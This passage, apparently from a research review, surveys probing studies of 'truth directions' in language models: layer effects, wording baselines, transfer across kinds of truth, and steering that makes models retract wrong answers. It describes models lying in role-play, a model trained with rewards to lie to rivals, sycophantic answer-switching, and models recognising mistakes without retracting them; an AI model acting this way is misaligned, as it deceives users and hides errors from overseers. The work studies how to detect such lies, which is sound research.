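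Bürger and colleagues removed differences between subjects and averaged over statements. Two directions then explained more than 60% of the remaining variation, and they were almost exactly t_G and t_P. No important third direction appeared when they added statements with "and" or "or", or translations into German. The pattern also appeared in models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Number comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P.

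The activations also contained some structure specific to each subject. With both directions removed, a new probe could still separate true and false statements about cities, but the direction it found did not carry over to other subjects. Training a probe only on cities may therefore produce a mixture of the general direction and one that works only for cities.

Their recommended probe finds t_G and then adjusts the cut-off according to a statement's polarity. On subjects left out of training, it classified 94% of statements correctly, about the same as an ordinary linear probe trained on both polarities. Some of its errors came from the cut-off. For example, true and false statements about cities separated perfectly along t_G, but the probe still labelled about 200 false ones as true.

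The difference was larger when they tested the probes on lies the model told in role-play, such as an estate agent denying that a house has termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, their probe scored 94% and the ordinary linear probe 79%. The model usually lied when it had an incentive to and was honest otherwise, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the incentive. Their probe got 82% right on replies where the model was honest despite an incentive to lie, but there were only six of these. They did not try pushing activations along either direction, so this study offers no evidence about use.

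### The same model, layer by layer

*Truth is Universal* concentrated on one layer of each model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) then proposed that whether a probe carries over from affirmative to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. In April 2026, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that it can also depend on the layer. They probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using nine tasks:

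| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Conjunction | Two city facts joined by "and", such as one about Paris and one about Dortmund |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
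| Two counts over six cities | A claim that exactly two of six listed cities are in Germany and one is in Greece |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

All six factual tasks use the locations of cities, so the later tasks mostly add steps rather than new kinds of knowledge. False answers in the arithmetic tasks are off by at most 10, so a probe can't succeed just by checking whether an answer is roughly the right size.

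In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on single affirmative facts was almost perfect on those from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers, it worked well on both kinds of statement. A researcher who tested the probe only on affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 4.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions from the 2024 study. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of it and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more.

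These shares fit the earlier calculation. If the two directions are at right angles and their shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine of the angle between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

At layer 7, the cosine between the directions is (0.1 − 0.38)/(0.1 + 0.38) = −0.58, so they are partly opposed. At layer 12 the cosine is 0, so they are at right angles, and in later layers it is positive. Marks and Tegmark had already seen the same pattern across layers in a different model.

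Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane with two truth directions appears in a transitional stage of processing and is not a universal feature of how models represent truth. That seems right for this model. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread, but the two directions are also equally strong at that layer. Their general direction still worked there, but a study of layer 7 or layer 20 would have led to a different conclusion about how many directions matter.

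Poulis and colleagues also say that probes on early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. But a position along t_P doesn't reveal polarity, so it might be more accurate to say that the early layers represent whether Paris belongs with France, before the model has combined this with "not". If so, an early probe reads information needed to judge the sentence, and treating its output as the model's belief about the whole sentence would be a mistake.

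### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task and found that truth became readable in later layers for harder tasks. The probes for single facts, negations, conjunctions and counting over two cities were almost perfect in early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and longer lists peaked much later. Counting over two cities may have been easy because the model can check whether both are in the named country without counting. Lengthening the list to three cities lowered the AUROC from about 1 to roughly 0.8, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

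The probes transferred even less well. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city counting had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counting, while a probe trained on five-city counting reached 0.82. The activations therefore carried some information about whether the count was right, but along a different direction. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations did well on that task but much worse on two operations, and one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

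It is unclear how much these failures count against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for correct verdicts only on questions the model should be able to answer, and a small model may be unable to check a three-step calculation in a single pass. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers. Their sentences also get longer as the tasks get harder. They probed only the final token, and a probe at another token or a nonlinear probe might have detected truth. The five-city result is the strongest evidence against a single direction, because the activations in that case contained usable information that the simpler task's probe missed.

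### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the model read only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost at right angles to those found without it. In certain layers, probes trained on plain statements also did much worse when tested on activations from the question prompt.

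Including a question made some kinds of transfer easier. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on one arithmetic operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without a question, and 1.0 with one. The probe trained on two operations transferred weakly without a question but averaged 0.96 with one. Transfer to counting over longer lists stayed poor. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improved transfer from counting tasks to simple facts.

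Two control prompts replaced the question with "Green table running bright." and "Read the following sentence." Both changed the truth directions somewhat but left transfer between tasks much as it was without a prompt. Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer:" produced directions close to those for plain statements. So the improvement seems to require both a request for a judgement and a point in the text where the model is about to give one. Activations at that point may partly represent the answer the model is about to write. If so, better transfer there would be weaker evidence of a representation of truth shared across tasks.

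### How much the wording gives away

A probe can also succeed because the text itself reveals the label. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured this for several well-known probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark. It trained simple classifiers on the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in each statement, without using a language model. Only the part of a probe's score above these classifiers' accuracy can be credited to the language model.

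Within a single set, the floor was close to the 50% expected from guessing for most kinds of statement, including cities (46%). But it was 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than", because a sentence that begins with "ninety-eight is larger than", for example, is nearly always true. A high score from a probe trained and tested on either of these two sets is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

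Transfer between sets is a better test. Garg trained the wording classifier on the same statements as the published mass-mean probe and tested both on another set. These are the percentages correct:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13 billion | Probe, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
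| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

Garg expresses a probe's success as the share of the possible improvement over the floor that it achieves. In the top row this is (97 − 49)/(100 − 49), or 94%. These shares are approximate because a better wording classifier could raise the floor, but the floor would have to rise a long way to explain the results in the top two rows.

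But a wording classifier has no information about Spanish, so beating it shows only that the language model contributed some relevant knowledge. A probe that detected familiar pairings would also beat the classifier on affirmative translations. Negated translations are a better test, because such a probe would get nearly all of them wrong. The published probes got 96% and 99% of them right.

The bottom two rows give results without training on both forms. Cues learned from "larger than" are exactly backwards for "smaller than", and the 13-billion-parameter model's probe did hardly better than a classifier could from the wording alone. The floor for negated cities is only 35% because the classifier had memorised city-country pairs that reappear there with the opposite label. A simpler classifier scored 47%.

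The largest model's probe scored only 37% on negated cities after training on affirmative ones, well below the smaller model's 75%. This fits poorly with Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models represent truth more abstractly. The score may be low because they probed the largest model at a layer where the polarity-sensitive direction was still stronger, but Poulis and colleagues tested no model of that size.

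### What counts as one decoding method

Herrmann and Levinstein count opposed directions as separate decoding schemes. By that standard, Llama-3.1-8B fails uniformity across sentence forms at layer 7 but comes close to meeting it in the later layers, on the same statements about cities. A claim that a model has one truth direction is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer. The evidence for such a direction is good if researchers train on both affirmative and negated statements, use a middle or late layer, and keep to facts that the model can recall and combine in a step or two.

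These choices also make it easy to overstate the result. If a researcher tries every layer and reports the one where the probe works on negated statements, those statements have helped to select the probe and can no longer be used to test it. A fair test would choose the layer using statements about cities and their negations, then apply the same probe to statements about other subjects.

We don't have the model's own answers on harder statements, and we need them to interpret the probe's failure there. If the model could reliably answer whether two of five cities are in Germany while the direction for simple facts classified such statements with near-chance accuracy, the model would be relying on some other representation, and uniformity would fail. If its answers were no better than chance, the probe's failure would be weak evidence about how the model represents what it believes.

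## Truth across subjects and situations: five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

A model may have beliefs about much more than simple statements about cities, and researchers disagree about whether one decoding method also works for subjects as different as trivia, logic and fiction. Some report a single truth direction that carries over to new subjects, while others report several unrelated ones.

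### One direction or several

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, each with correct and incorrect answers. A linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA got 82% of new TruthfulQA items right but only 54% on eight datasets from other tasks. They then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, which belonged to three kinds of task left out of training. These probes got about 70%, compared with 65% when the researchers asked the model, Llama 2 7B, whether each answer was right. The variety of datasets mattered more than the amount of data, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

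"One direction" has a looser meaning here than in the studies of cities. The probe's input combined activations from several parts of the model into one long vector, so its direction doesn't lie in the activations of any single layer.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, came to the opposite conclusion, that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". They let four models write free answers to questions from ten datasets and trained probes to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The probes worked best at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at these words reached an AUROC of 0.85 for one Mistral model, while a baseline that used only the model's output scores there reached 0.75. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on other datasets, most did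 better than chance but few beat this baseline. Those that did were mainly trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with a higher similarity tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). A probe trained on six datasets still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

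This disagreement arises partly because the studies measured different things. As Poulis and colleagues point out, Orgad's and Azizian's groups probed whether a model's own answer was correct, whereas studies of truth directions usually supply the statements to be judged. Liu, Chen and colleagues also supplied the answers. A model may believe its own wrong answer, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would then miss the error. To predict the error, a probe has to detect something else, such as uncertainty, whose signs may well differ between trivia and arithmetic. Poor transfer between probes for correct answers is therefore weaker evidence against a uniform representation of belief than it appears.

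### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. On their view, a model has some directions that mark truth in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of statement:

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Triangles have three sides. | Triangles have four sides. |
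| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", said of telling a jury the correct information | "This is wrong", said of the same act |

They had another language model write about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, removed the poor ones by hand, and took 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset. They presented each generated statement as Llama's reply to "Please tell me a fact." They then averaged the activations over the reply and trained a linear probe on each kind.

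Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement, and the probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, the probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. This agreement covers a much wider range of statements than a set about cities could, including claims that are true only in a story.

Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe that transferred best among these same kinds of statement, so the transfer scores are somewhat inflated. They also made false statements by editing true ones, sometimes by adding "not", which would make "not" a cue to falsehood in the first four sets. The ethical examples partly guard against this problem, since "This is not wrong" is often the true reply in that set.

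### Agreeing with an expert

These probes did much worse on the two kinds of lie. The first is sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked Llama multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, after a short biography in which a user with impressive credentials said which answer they believed was right. They counted it as a lie if the model had first chosen A but now agreed with a user who said D. They paired each lie with a case in which the same user said A and the model again answered A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

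Llama switched its answer 8.5% of the time. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely separated the switched answers from the unswitched ones (AUROC about 0.55), and earlier researchers' probes failed too. A probe trained on the sycophantic answers themselves did very well, so the activations did differ between the two cases.

The switched answers may not have been lies. If a physics professor tells you that the answer to a hard physics question is D, you may reasonably come to believe it. Llama switched more often when it had been less confident, as a reasonable listener would. If the model had been persuaded, it would believe its final answer in both cases, and a good truth probe would score both as true. The probe's AUROC would be about 0.5, which is close to what Ying and colleagues found. They got similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly,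 but an expert can talk someone out of a correct answer too. Repeating the test with users who claim no expertise would help, since agreeing with them is harder to explain as learning.

Fine-tuning seems to increase the gap. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which have had only pre-training. Using a different probe setting, they found that probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only with this setting. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Fine-tuning might instead make a model more inclined to accept what users tell it, so that more of its switched answers are sincere. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because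 no one changed the representation to see whether the model became less sycophantic.

### When the user expects a falsehood

For the second kind of lie, Ying and colleagues put Azaria and Mitchell's statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Only a false statement now does what the user asked, so they label the true statements in this expectation-inverted set as lies.

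| Prompt | Statement | True? | What the user asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a fact | Paris is the capital of France. | yes | yes |
| Tell me a fact | Berlin is the capital of France. | no | no |
| Pretend to be dishonest | Paris is the capital of France. | yes | no |
| Pretend to be dishonest | Berlin is the capital of France. | no | yes |

Probes trained under the first prompt again did little better than chance. A probe trained on the inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its sign would raise this to about 0.72, so the probe had learned something related to truth but with the labels swapped.

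Such results are ambiguous because truth and the expected reply coincide in the first two rows of the table, so a probe trained on those rows could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth, because a probe trained on conversations of both kinds ranked every rival case correctly. The prompt states the bit, however, so the second probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than a belief.

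Jayabahu labelled the conversations with rivals by what was true, which pushed the second probe towards tracking truth. Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their sets together, and it did about as well on each set as the best single probe. They call what it found a domain-general truth direction. But under their labels, this probe must classify "Paris is the capital of France" as honest after the first prompt and as a lie after the second, so the direction can't simply record which statements are true. It may be closer to recording whether a reply is the one the situation calls for, which could be useful for detecting lies but isn't the same as belief. Leaving out the inverted set, or labelling it by truth, would make the result easier to interpret.

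### When low cosines mislead

Ying and colleagues also explain why earlier studies may have exaggerated how different truth directions are. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In their data, most of the variation lay along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions scarcely affect its scores, but an ordinary cosine counts them equally. So they weight the comparison by how much the test activations vary:

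similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / [√(w_A · Σw_A) √(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. If the activations vary independently along the two coordinates, with a variance of 9 along the first and 0.01 along the second, the weighted similarity is (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98.

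Across pairs of sets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, before the scores are squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The numerator is the covariance between the scores, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. If a probe trained on a subject is nearly perfect there, another probe will do well on that subject roughly to the extent that its scores agree with the first one's. The measure shows that two probes disagree but not why. It also requires labelled statements from the new subject, which a researcher could use to measure transfer directly.

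A low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate truths. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that directions for correct answers on three sets of questions were almost at right angles in five models, with no cosine above 0.31. Probes with ordinary cosines this low could still give similar scores. Azizian and colleagues' cosines are also higher than they seem. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would suggest some relationship. Their evidence from failed transfer doesn't depend on cosines and is harder to dismiss.

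### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions exist together, Ying and colleagues used a procedure they call Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). Besides their own sets, they included three older tests of deception, such as one in which a model hides insider trading. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on all the sets together and save its direction.
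2. Ablate that direction from every activation, then train a new probe on what is left. Repeat this to collect several general directions, all at right angles to one another.
3. Do the same for smaller groups of related sets.
4. With all of these directions gone, train a probe on one set at a time.

The first five general directions each worked well on every set. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on insider trading. The directions from the last step still classified statements in their own sets well, but most were near chance on the others.

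The phrase "the general direction" is misleading, since at least five directions can serve as one. A specific direction, which separates true from false in one set of statements and nowhere else, may only reflect how someone wrote that set. Wording classifiers like Garg's could test this. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) offers some evidence that specific directions aren't just noise. It found separate truth directions for different categories of statement in fourteen small models, and the angles between these directions followed a similar pattern in every pair of models. But the wording of the statements could have contributed to that pattern.

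In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues removed all the information about one kind of truth that a linear probe could use, then retrained the probes for the other kinds. These probes were still almost perfect on their own kind, but now transferred to some of the others and failed completely on the rest. This suggests that different groups of kinds of truth share different directions. The removal should have ruined all the probes if every kind relied on only a single shared direction, and should have left transfer among the others unchanged if the kinds had nothing in common.

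### What a held-out subject would add

Ying and colleagues infer from the joint probe's success that a general direction exists and that the single-subject probes failed to find it. An invented example shows what this inference requires. Suppose a true statement has one of the activations below, and a false statement on the same subject has the negative of that activation.

| Subject | Model with a shared direction | Model with separate directions |
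|---|---|---|
| Cities | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Jobs | (1, −2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Physics | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

In the first model, the first coordinate always marks truth. But a mass-mean probe trained on cities points along (1, 2, 0) and gives true statements about jobs a total of 1 − 4 = −3, so it gets them all wrong. Failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that a general direction is missing. In the second model, the same kind of probe gives every statement about jobs a total of 0, so it does no better than guessing.

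We can now train a joint probe on cities and jobs. It points along (1, 0, 0) in the first model and (1, 1, 0) in the second, and it separates true from false statements perfectly on both subjects in both models. We therefore can't distinguish the models by the probe's accuracy on the subjects it was trained on. We can distinguish them by testing it on physics, where its accuracy is perfect in the first model and at chance in the second.

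Azizian and colleagues found that adding separately trained probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly at right angles, since overlapping directions should interfere. But adding the two probes gives the joint probe's direction in both invented models, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

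The evidence from held-out subjects is mixed. The probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, which is already a test of this sort. Liu, Chen and colleagues' probe got about 70% on unfamiliar kinds of task, well above chance but below the 79% for a linear probe also trained on those datasets. Azizian and colleagues' joint probe mostly failed, though it was trained on only six datasets. In one of Jayabahu's tests, a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 0.28 when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A new probe trained on that task reached an AUROC of 1, so the information was present in another form.

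The held-out material also has to differ in more than subject. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe transferred perfectly among lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model, but warns that the probe may have learned the template the lies shared.

Ying and colleagues don't report training a joint probe on everything except sycophantic answers and then testing it on those answers. If such a probe succeeded, that would be good evidence for a shared representation, because training could not have added a separate direction for sycophancy. A failure would be weaker evidence against a shared representation, since a probe trained on a different mixture of datasets might have succeeded.

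### The most uniform direction may not be the one in use

A direction could pass such a test and still play no part in what the model writes. Ying and colleagues looked at this in Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

D = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then steered the model at layer 15, either along a general direction or along one of 14 specific ones. On average, the specific directions raised D by 0.05, which means the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered D by 0.07, so the ratio fell by about 7%. Where the model had been most confident in the correct answer, the specific directions raised D by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. The directions that raised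 D did so mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

If a general representation of truth helped the model answer questions, pushing along the general direction should have favoured the correct answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may only be a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses the specific ones. The second invented model is an example, since a probe along (1, 1, 0) reads two subjects at once although the model represents them separately.

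The test was somewhat unfair to the general direction. All the questions were factual, which favored the specific directions learned from facts, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. A fairer comparison would include questions from every domain. The effects are also small, and Ying and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of equal size.

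Other experiments support the same conclusion, however. Training one of Marks and Tegmark's probes on more varied data made it transfer better but weakened its effect on the model's answers. Jayabahu found something similar in a version of Gemma that he had instructed to lie to rivals. When the secret bit was 1, pushing along the direction trained on both allies and rivals moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. The direction trained only on allies identified the truth less accurately, but pushing along it moved the share between 16% and 93%. He pushed the same way on every trial, so he may have shifted the model towards one answer rather than changed what it represented as true.

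This is a problem for Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, which requires the same representation to meet both the uniformity and use criteria but doesn't specify how to weigh a more uniform direction against one the model uses more. A defender could count the whole group of specific directions as one representation, which the joint probe reads all at once and the model uses one part at a time. But then the uniformity would belong more to the researcher's probe than to the model. Grouping the directions would also give no reason to trust the probe on a new subject, such as the merits of a job candidate, because the direction the model uses there might not be in the group.

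## Use: changing a model's belief about its own answer

Steering results for general and specific directions suggest that a direction can distinguish true statements from false ones across many subjects and still have little effect on what a model writes. Use therefore needs its own tests, which must take into account that a belief affects behaviour only in combination with an aim. People who realise they have given a wrong answer may keep quiet if they are bluffing, so a researcher who looks for corrections is testing for a belief and an aim together.

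Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested how a model's confidence and the threshold it is given each affect whether it answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o multiple-choice questions and recorded its confidence in the option it chose. They then repeated the questions, telling it to answer only if it was more than T% confident and otherwise to pick an extra option that meant asking for help. Confidence and the threshold T had about equal effects on whether it answered. GPT-4o was also more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or ask for help at a threshold of about 46%. Someone who assumed it followed the rule exactly would therefore have inferred from its choices that its confidence was about 46%.

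Researchers can test use by changing only a model's belief while keeping its aim fixed. A model's belief about an answer it has just given suits this test well, because a chatbot trained to be helpful has a reason to take back an answer it believes is wrong.

### Wrong answers the model could have caught

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied retraction, which they define as a model immediately acknowledging, without being prompted, that its answer is wrong. They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other gives the name of a celebrity's lesser-known parent and asks for the child.

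They sampled answers from each model and then tested whether it knew the relevant facts. If a model had named Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in a particular place, they asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies showed that it didn't fit the original question, which meant the model knew enough to catch the mistake. They also collected correct answers that the model could confirm in the same way. They then placed each answer at the start of the model's reply and let it continue. A larger model judged whether the continuation retracted the answer, and it agreed with human judgements on 77 of 80 examples.

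The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen 2.5 7B 11%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama retracted more, but still only 53%.

### A probe trained on other questions

The models may have believed their wrong answers when they gave them, or they may have recognised the mistakes without saying so. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 answers to trivia and science questions, half of them correct. None of this data involved retraction. They then applied the probes to the activation at the end of each answer in their own datasets.

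The probes were poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but much better at separating answers the model later retracted from those it didn't. The retracted answers tended to have low probe readings. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure a momentary belief, which can conflict with the model's answer to a direct question about the same fact.

Whether an answer is true still helps predict whether Llama will retract it. The reported figures imply that Llama retracted 172 answers to the birthplace questions, of which 155 were wrong. Wrongness would therefore predict retraction with an AUROC of about 0.73. The more important comparison is between the probe's results for truth and for retraction. If the probe had simply failed on unfamiliar questions, it should have predicted both badly.

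The result raises a problem for the accuracy criterion, which penalizes a probe for correctly reading a false belief. The criterion is meant to apply only where the model should know the answer, and here the model had been shown to have the relevant facts. But it had produced the wrong answers itself, so it may well have been mistaken at that moment.

### Pushing the belief both ways

As a steering vector, Yang and Jia used the mass-mean direction from incorrect to correct trivia and science answers. They added a multiple of this vector to make an answer look correct to the model, or subtracted it to make the answer look incorrect. They changed only the activations at the answer's last token, over a range of layers, and left the rest of the reply alone. These are the percentages of wrong answers that each model retracted:

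| Model | Questions | No steering | Towards "incorrect" | Towards "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Birthplace | 26 | 93 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Celebrity | 15 | 77 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Birthplace | 11 | 84 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Celebrity | 3 | 70 | 1 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Birthplace | 13 | 76 | 0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Celebrity | 2 | 74 | 0 |

Steering towards "incorrect" didn't make the models better at finding mistakes. The figures for Llama's birthplace questions imply that it also retracted 87% of its correct answers, up from 3%. We would expect this from a change in belief, since someone who comes to believe that a correct answer is wrong will take it back too.

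The wording of the question had a large effect on retraction rates without steering and a small effect with steering. Llama retracted 46% of its wrong answers with one phrasing and 6% with another. Steering towards "incorrect" raised both rates to 89%.

### Further checking and a changed record of the answer

Steering worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama stopped right after the answer in 74% of the birthplace cases. Steering towards "correct" raised this to 99%, and steering towards "incorrect" lowered it to 0.2%. When the model continued, it tended to add details such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the conflict with the question. Steering could also make a model state the conflict immediately. In one case, Olmo wrote that Sterling K. Brown wasn't from Johannesburg and named Sharlto Copley instead.

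To test whether steering did more than change whether the model stopped after its answer, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue. This alone raised Llama's retractions of wrong answers from 26% to 57%. Steering then raised the rate to 97% in one direction and lowered it to 32% in the other. Stopping can't be the whole explanation for Qwen either. Without steering, Qwen almost never stopped after answering birthplace questions, yet it retracted only 11% of its wrong answers to them.

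The other pathway runs through attention. When a model writes a new token, attention weights determine how much it draws from each earlier token, and value vectors contain the information it draws. Steering towards "incorrect" made the model attend slightly more to the name it had given. To find out whether this mattered, Yang and Jia copied either the attention weights or the value vectors at the answer's last token from a steered run into an unsteered one. These are the percentages of wrong answers that Llama retracted with "is" added:

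| Copied from the steered run | Birthplace | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 | 14 |
| Attention weights | 59 | 16 |
| Value vectors | 98 | 56 |
| Everything (full steering) | 97 | 82 |

So the extra attention to the answer contributed little. The change in the information about the answer that later tokens drew on mattered more. But the relative importance of the pathways varied. Without the added "is", copying the value vectors raised Llama's retraction rate on the birthplace questions to only 54%, compared with 93% for full steering. In Olmo, steering at the usual strength worked mainly by changing the next token. After adding "is", Yang and Jia had to more than triple the strength to get a clear effect.

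### Why this is better evidence than "false" for "true"

Marks and Tegmark prompted the model to judge whether a statement was TRUE or FALSE, and their intervention changed which word it favoured. A vector could do that by raising the probability of one word, without affecting anything the model would use in another task. In the retraction study, the model had to start a correction without being asked for a verdict, and it often gave a reason that fitted the question. The vector came from answers to other questions, and none of those answers were retractions.

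As another check, Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", which raised the share of wrong birthplace answers it retracted to 85%. They then applied the vector from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Retractions rose to 100% in one direction and fell to 28% in the other, and the model kept its new wording. A vector that only made a fixed phrase more probable would be unlikely to work with both wordings of a retraction.

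The evidence is still narrower than the record-player case Herrmann and Levinstein imagine, because taking back an answer is close to calling it false. The evidence would be stronger if the model used the altered belief to decide something else, such as whether to book Sterling K. Brown for a festival of actors from Johannesburg.

### Two answers competing inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used a different design to test a possible sign of consciousness in AI systems, one that requires a system's beliefs to guide its actions. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with a false answer. One prompt cited the BBC for the claim that New York is France's capital, then asked the model to name the capital. The models reasoned in writing before giving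 a final answer.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues treat the representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs. To measure them, they take an activation from the model's reasoning and insert it in place of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation counts as encoding Paris. The dominance of an answer is the share of activations that encode it:

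dominance difference = share encoding the true answer − share encoding the false answer

If 18 of 40 activations encode Paris and 6 encode New York, the difference is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

On plain factual questions, Gemma's median difference was 0.45. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer neutrally, as in "New York is a city", and to −0.35 when the prompt asserted the falsehood. Attributing the falsehood to an encyclopedia lowered the score more than attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post. The model's final answer also tended to match the dominant representation. This correlation is only weak evidence that the model uses the representation, because the model names the candidate answers in its written reasoning, so the activations may partly record what it has already written.

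They therefore found a point in the reasoning where an activation encoded the answer the model was not going to choose, and added twice that activation to every tenth token's activation until just before the final answer. They counted a trial as a success if the gap between the two answers' pre-softmax scores moved in the intended direction. Success rates ranged from 66.7% to 85.4% across the two models, both directions and two tasks. The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Tom asked his son to drive so that he could sleep."

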